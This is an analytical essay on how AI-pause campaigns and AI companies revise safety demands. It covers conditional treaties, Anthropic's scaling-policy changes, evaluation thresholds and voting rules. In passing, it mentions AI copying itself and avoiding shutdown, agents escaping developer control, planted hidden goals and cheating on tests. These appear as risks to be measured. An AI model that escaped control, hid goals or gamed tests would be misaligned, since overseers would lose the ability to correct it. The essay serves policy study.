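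Strongly reassuring evidence would have to be hard to explain if AI were dangerous. MIRI's years-long record of solved alignment problems might qualify, especially if researchers had predicted the results before each new generation of models appeared. Finke also mentions the possibility that researchers could identify all the concepts a powerful model uses and explain its output from them. That would make hidden goals much easier to detect, but researchers have not yet agreed on a precise test of success.

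### Can any evidence refute the demand?

Some critics think the case for a pause is impossible to refute. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains less evidence than its title would lead a reader to expect. They think developers have steadily made AI models safer through trial and error, and that this record should count as evidence. Other critics of MIRI object that it rarely makes specific predictions about what should happen before a catastrophe, so no ordinary event can prove it wrong. The objection is a serious one, even though Barnett and colleagues run an AI company and have an interest in the answer.

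One reader of Barnett and colleagues replied that they were wrong to insist on empirical evidence alone. Engineers can reject a bridge design because of a calculation, without waiting for the bridge to fall. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that humanity gets only one try at superintelligence, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure. If so, nobody should run the decisive experiment, and success with weaker systems is only indirect evidence. This explains why their theory is difficult to test, but doesn't make it more likely to be true.

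Campaigners also argue that developers should bear the burden of proof. The September 2026 coalition compared AI with medicines and aircraft, whose makers must satisfy a regulator before selling them. MIRI's researchers point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10% risk and would kill far fewer people. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's proposed treaty, the speaker adds that nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous. On this view, uncertainty is a reason to stop early, and developers are responsible for reducing it.

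This is a good answer to who should produce the evidence, but it doesn't say how much would be enough. A drug company can find out which trials a regulator expects, and regulators approve drugs that harm some patients because the benefits are greater. PauseAI's 2024 proposal demands a guarantee, which no medicine or aircraft could provide. The coalition's condition, certification against international standards, is closer to the drug model. Those standards still have to be written, and Pielemeier found that three of the four letters he compared called for shared standards.

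A campaign could also have good reason to change its demand while still believing that superintelligence is dangerous. It may be impossible to prove that superintelligence would be safe without building it, but researchers can study whether a treaty would hold, what downsides a delay would have, and whether a milder rule would reduce the risk as much.

PauseAI has done little to prepare for being wrong about the danger. Da Rui and Fournes list five ways in which their movement could fail, with warning signs and safeguards for each. These include a reputation for opposing technology, an association with violence, and competition with better projects for money, but not the discovery that advanced AI is safer than the group believed. It is sensible to warn members that AI companies may claim to have solved the problem when they haven't, but members would also need some way to tell whether such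 a claim is true.

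## Which rules and structures make revision easier?

Da Rui and Fournes promise that PauseAI will support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerges. Someone would still have to notice it, and the group would have to agree to act. Rules written in advance can help with both problems, and campaigns, companies and governments have tried several kinds.

### Demands with built-in conditions

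With a conditional demand, an advocacy group calls for a restriction only if something specified happens. Because the demand already states what bad news would trigger the restriction, the group can respond to good or bad news without changing its demand or admitting a mistake.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by a Dutch nonprofit, the Existential Risk Observatory, works this way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes its main steps. Countries agree on a training compute threshold above which developers must accept close oversight. Auditors then examine the model and the company's information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes oversees the audits and can pause development if it finds the risks unacceptable. The observatory has suggested that developers might have to show that the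 risk of losing control is below 0.002% a year, a limit it takes from nuclear reactors.

This treaty would not restrict today's models, so it could win over people who think a pause is premature. But it leaves the institutes to decide when to pause, which is the hardest question. One reader complained about this in 2024, and the observatory agreed that others would have to work out the answer.

The institutes may not be able to answer it yet. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless. Answering biology questions, for example, is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. Righetti suggests first identifying the evidence that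 would persuade policymakers, such as a randomized trial of whether novices could make a bioweapon with a model's help, and then designing practical tests based on it.

Compute thresholds also need regular adjustment as algorithms improve. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a limit of 10²¹ operations, while PauseAI's was 10,000 times higher. Miotti and Wasil wanted member countries to review their limit at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler thought thresholds might need revising every couple of months.

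Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, review its limits on chemicals at least every four years with help from expert panels. A two-thirds vote is enough to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member. The original text required members to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved the date to 1996. Members also relaxed the rules for a few essential uses, such as asthma inhalers. But scientists could measure the ozone layer and industry had found substitutes for CFCs, advantages that an AI treaty would not have.

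### Anthropic's promise to pause

An organization that sets a condition may also remove it before it takes effect. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that promise in February 2026, though it did not lower any existing safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

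Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the end.
- Governments had acted slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
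- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. A RAND report had called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

The company also argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

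The first two reasons are based on experience with the policy, which is a kind of evidence. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and its commercial interest explains the change at least as well. The timing also counts against the company. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research. By its own account, it rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, where keeping the promise might have been expensive.

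thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite, thought that making such specific commitments had been a mistake and preferred aspirational goals.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes three promises that depend on competitors:

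| Situation | Promise |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model above its automated-research threshold, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

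These promises do not require a delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is probably when a delay would matter most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. OpenAI's policy has a similar exception, according to *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*. If a rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, provided that it publicly acknowledges the adjustment and stays more protective than the rival.

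One way to meet Anthropic's automated-research threshold is for AI to help double the pace of progress in AI capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

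Under the current policy, meeting the threshold leads to more security research, closer monitoring of AI development and outside review of some risk reports, but it does not require a pause. Yet on 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive said no incident had caused the delay. The company's shares rose by about 7%. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

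A company can therefore slow down without a binding promise, but then it also decides when to speed up. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes several schemes that could reduce developers' fear of losing to rivals. In one, several developers use the same auditor, and all of them pause if any of their models fails its tests. In another, the law requires developers to run tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities. The voluntary schemes might violate antitrust law, which forbids some agreements between competitors. A campaign that asks for conditional promises should also ask for someone outside the company who can enforce them.

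### Dated versions and planned reviews

Anthropic has kept a better public record of its changes than PauseAI has. It has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, with notes explaining the revisions and, for several, marked-up comparisons. It also keeps the original wording of its old safety goals. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that in February the company set a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, with a deadline of January 2027, and in October reported meeting it.

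Outsiders can use such a record to question the company's motives. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one evaluation three days late. The company explained that rushing made the tests worse, which is reasonable, but the change also made its obligation easier to meet. In May 2025, the same month it put its security standard into effect, it narrowed the set of insiders the standard had to guard against.

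A log works only if the important changes appear in it. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November threshold decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. He traced the decision by comparing three versions of the company's filing.

PauseAI puts a date on its proposal but does not list the changes or give reasons for them. Adding a short note under each version would take almost no effort and would show whether a threshold changed because of new evidence or because someone was tidying the page. The stated reason might not be the real one, but others could check it against events.

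Scheduled reviews make a group look at its demand even when nobody is complaining about it. The interval matters, as Anthropic's missed deadline shows. People rush reviews that are too frequent, but the Montreal Protocol's maximum interval of four years would be far too long for AI.

A review is more useful if the group has already said what would change its mind, as the Treatment Action Group did before the saquinavir decision and the think tank CFG did in one clause of its 2024 recommendations. Both groups had to leave room for judgment, so such a statement cannot force a group to act, though ignoring it can be embarrassing.

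### Votes and separate researchers

A member vote can settle a dispute that leaders are afraid to address, and members may be more willing to accept a result they helped decide. The Finnish Greens changed their position on nuclear power through such a vote. In August 2015, after two years of research and consultation, delegates from Amnesty International's national sections met in Dublin and voted for a policy of decriminalizing consensual sex work. Opponents, including many women's rights campaigners, argued that the policy would protect pimps and buyers.

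Amnesty published the final policy in May 2016 together with studies of four countries, so the public could not read those studies until nine months after the vote. A better order would be to publish the research, allow time for criticism, and then vote. Votes also attract organized factions, as the Sierra Club found when opponents of immigration ran for its board. If members joined because of the existing demand, a vote may only confirm it.

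A research unit separate from the campaign can look for problems that campaigners would rather not find. Friends of the Earth in Britain used an outside institute for this. It commissioned the Tyndall Centre, which studies climate change, to review research on new nuclear plants, and published the review in 2013. The group continued to oppose new reactors, but in 2014 its policy director said the biggest risk was that they took too long to build and cost too much. The review may have helped change the group's reasons for opposing them, although rising construction costs were already well known.

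To be independent, a campaign's researchers need their own budget, access to the relevant facts, and the right to publish. METR had much of the access it needed when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, but Anthropic could remove confidential information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted. A campaign's research unit should have at least those rights, even when the campaign's director objects.

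### When opponents learn from each other

Under the advocacy coalition framework, three conditions help opposing coalitions learn from each other. The first is a forum that follows professional norms and is prestigious enough that experts from both sides have to take part. The second is a question that people can answer with accepted data. The third is moderate conflict, so that both sides care enough to study the question but do not feel that their core beliefs are at stake.

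The evidence for these conditions is suggestive but limited. Weible and Sabatier (2009) compared surveys of people involved in environmental policy at Lake Tahoe in 1984, when the two sides were fighting, and in 2001, after they had begun to work together. Their beliefs were closer in the second survey, but some of the respondents were different, and cooperation may have followed agreement instead of causing it. Leach and colleagues (2014) studied ten American partnerships on fish and shellfish farming. Participants reported learning more where they found the process fair, trusted one another and thought the science was fairly certain. However, learning was self-reported, and none of the partnerships had to decide whether an industry should exist.

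For "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half skeptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither side moved much toward the other. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would report that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

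The participants discussed measurable questions in a professional setting, but they disagreed about core beliefs, so the framework would predict little learning. Such a meeting might still give a campaign a list of observable events that its critics accept as relevant, which it could use in its own advance statement.

### Grants that survive a change of mind

A funder could promise several years of support regardless of the position a group takes. The Ford Foundation's BUILD program, launched in 2016, came fairly close. It gave about 300 social justice organizations five years of flexible funding and help strengthening their management, at a total cost of about $1 billion. An evaluation commissioned by Ford found that the grants helped organizations become more stable and plan further ahead, but it relied heavily on what grantees reported and did not test whether they became more willing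 to revise their demands.

A multi-year grant removes the threat of immediate closure, but the group still wants to please its funder. In the last year of a five-year grant, it has to think about renewal like any other group. A rolling grant, which the funder extends each year so that three years always remain, would reduce this problem. The grant agreement could also require the group to publish a review of its demand each year but let the group decide the conclusion. GiveWell's response to No Lean Season suggests that a funder can reward honesty about bad results.

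Long grants guarantee money even to groups that ignore the evidence. If donors judge evidence well, they should be free to move their money. Long grants make most sense when donors are no better informed than the groups they fund, or have interests of their own.

### A demand that nobody can alter

PauseAI worries more about other people changing its demand than about failing to revise it itself. Its *Mitigating pause failures* does address the risk that a pause might never end, which would deprive people of AI's benefits and of its help against other threats to humanity. It proposes stating clearly when development should resume and restricting only the largest general models.

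PauseAI's safeguards against co-optation go beyond having a demand that is hard to change unnoticed. The group also plans to select staff who share its wariness of the industry and to pass that attitude on "almost constitutionally", through training materials and regular calls with local organizers.

Members who share that wariness may reject true reassurances as well as false ones. Researchers who solved the control problem would probably work at an AI company, and the company would announce it. Safeguards against mistaken changes to an organization's demands can therefore block justified changes too.

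A voting rule that makes justified revisions easier can also make mistaken ones easier. Suppose nine reviewers vote independently on whether to relax a demand. Each has a 70% chance of voting to relax it if that is justified and a 30% chance if it is not.

| Votes needed | Chance of making a justified change | Chance of making a mistaken change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.4% |

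The stricter rule nearly eliminates mistaken changes but also blocks more than half of the justified ones. Better-informed reviewers would reduce both kinds of error, which no voting rule can do. A group can also make some parts of its position harder to change than others. It might let a small panel adjust thresholds, require a member vote to replace the demand, and treat the ultimate goal as fixed. If it makes demands harder to relax than to strengthen, it should say so and explain why, because otherwise its record will make it look unwilling to consider good news.

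### Redrafting a demand from 2023

Suppose that a campaign adopted this demand in 2023, when the best public model scored about 86% on the MMLU exam:

> Governments should ban the training of any AI system that would score above 86% on MMLU until scientists can prove such systems safe.

By late 2026 many models have passed that score. The campaign could keep the old threshold and explain why. If it mainly fears AI that can build its own successors, it could instead use a version of METR's time horizon that covers research tasks. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* suggests a halt when METR's measure reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference, but describes the number as somewhat arbitrary.

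The new demand might read:

> Governments should ban training any AI system likely to succeed at least half the time on AI research tasks that take an expert more than two months. A public testing institute should decide which systems qualify and publish its evidence. We will review this limit every January and July. We will ask for a lower limit if the institute confirms that a system below it has escaped its developer's control. We will ask for a higher limit if, at two reviews in a row, no such escape has occurred and auditors find at least 95% of the hidden goals researchers planted in systems near the limit.

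If the campaign had adopted this text in January 2026, it would have been committed to strengthening its demand at the next review once that summer's breaches by agents below the line were confirmed. A model's low rate of cheating in tests would not have been enough to relax the demand, because the condition for relaxing it concerns hidden goals. Supporters and critics could both check whether the campaign kept its word. The text doesn't specify how far the line should move, so the campaign could still make a token change.

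Measurement would be difficult. Having one expert do each of 30 two-month tasks for comparison would take five years of expert work, so the institute would probably have to extrapolate from shorter tasks. Reviews twice a year might also be too infrequent. If the time horizon doubled every three and a half months, it would more than triple between reviews, so a model limited to three-week tasks in January could have a successor above the line by July. The ban therefore has to cover systems "likely" to reach the line, and companies could dispute which systems those are.

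The redraft is more than four times as long as the original. A volunteer can explain an exam score in one sentence but would need several minutes to explain planted goals and time horizons. Opponents would also have more details to attack, and a legislator could weaken one of them without most supporters noticing. The campaign could put a short slogan above the text, as PauseAI does when it asks governments to "Globally halt frontier AI development" until it is safe and under democratic control. But that slogan would go further than the redraft, which would let companies keep training frontier systems below the line. "No AI that can build its own successors" would be more accurate, though some people who joined to stop all frontier development would reasonably see it as a retreat.
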